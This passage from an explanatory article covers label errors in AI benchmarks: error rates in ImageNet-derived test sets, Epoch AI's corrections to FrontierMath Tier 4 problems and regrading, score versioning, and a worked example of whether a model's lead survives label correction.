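| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 293 | 2.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |

These are minimum figures only if the two models are as reliable on the derived sets as on ImageNet, which is unlikely for some of those sets. In the same study, both models did worse on toys and drawings than on other images, and ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings, so some of the excess is probably model error. The evidence for ImageNet-A is better because Guo's volunteer found wrong labels on about a tenth of the images that could be decided.

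Correcting ImageNet doesn't fix these six sets, because their images are different and their errors often come from overlapping or badly named categories. It helps more with sets such as ImageNet-C, which reuses ImageNet's images and can use the corrected labels.

### How to rescore and report

An auditor should correct an item if its right answer can be established, and remove it otherwise. Removing items changes what the benchmark measures, so the auditor should report how many of each kind were removed. FrontierMath lost 14% of its hardest tier but less than 2% of the others, which slightly lowered the share of very hard problems in the set.

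Regrading the saved answers is enough if only the gold label or the grader was wrong, but every model has to answer again if the question itself changed. Epoch AI had both cases when it fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One had a grader error, and five OpenAI models or settings gained a point after regrading. The other had an error in the problem statement, so Epoch AI gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10%. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its "high" setting solved it.

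With 48 problems in use at the time, each problem was worth 2.1 percentage points. Skipping the weakest models saved money and probably changed little, because they were unlikely to solve such a hard problem. But models with low scores had no chance to gain from the correction, and they were excluded based on scores that may themselves have been wrong. GPT-5.2 solved the problem at the "high" setting but not at the more intensive "xhigh" setting, which shows that the result of a single run can depend on luck. Several runs per model would make such corrections more reliable.

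Old and new scores should not appear in the same ranking. A model that scored 40% on the old FrontierMath may be as good as one that scored 60% on the new version. After the June correction, backlist quotes Epoch AI as saying that it had published new scores for "a selection of notable models" and that others would follow. Epoch AI keeps the old version online under its own version number, so readers can tell which scores are comparable. Publishing both versions also lets other people measure the effect of the correction, as in the ImageNet table above.

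Epoch AI has launched Benchmark Reviews, an initiative to audit AI benchmarks and collect information on their quality (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It is a public starting point for readers who want to know whether anyone has audited a benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers run an automatic screen such as theirs before every release and have several annotators judge the flagged items. They also recommend that leaderboards use a subset of verified items and report how uncertain the ranking is. This is sound advice for finding errors with little effort, but their screen missed some wrong queries, so maintainers also have to check a random sample of the items it didn't flag.

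Maintainers should do that random check after correcting the benchmark, because the number of repairs is a poor guide to the accuracy of the new labels, as BIRD's revision showed. If they check 200 random items and find 4 errors, they can report a label accuracy of 98%, with a 95% interval of 95.0% to 99.2%. They should also say whether they count ambiguous questions as errors.

The same kind of sample can show whether one model's lead over another would remain after label errors are corrected. Suppose model A leads model B by 1.5 points on the original benchmark. An auditor checks 500 random items, corrects the errors and regrades both models. The corrections change the gap on nine items, six in favor of B and three in favor of A. The estimated effect is 3 out of 500, or 0.6 points in B's favor, with a 95% interval from 0.6 points in A's favor to 1.8 points in B's favor.

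Label errors alone could therefore have produced the 1.5-point lead, so it is not enough to conclude that A is better. They could not explain a 3-point lead, but the auditor would still have to test that lead against sampling error, because a different set of equally good questions could also have changed the gap.
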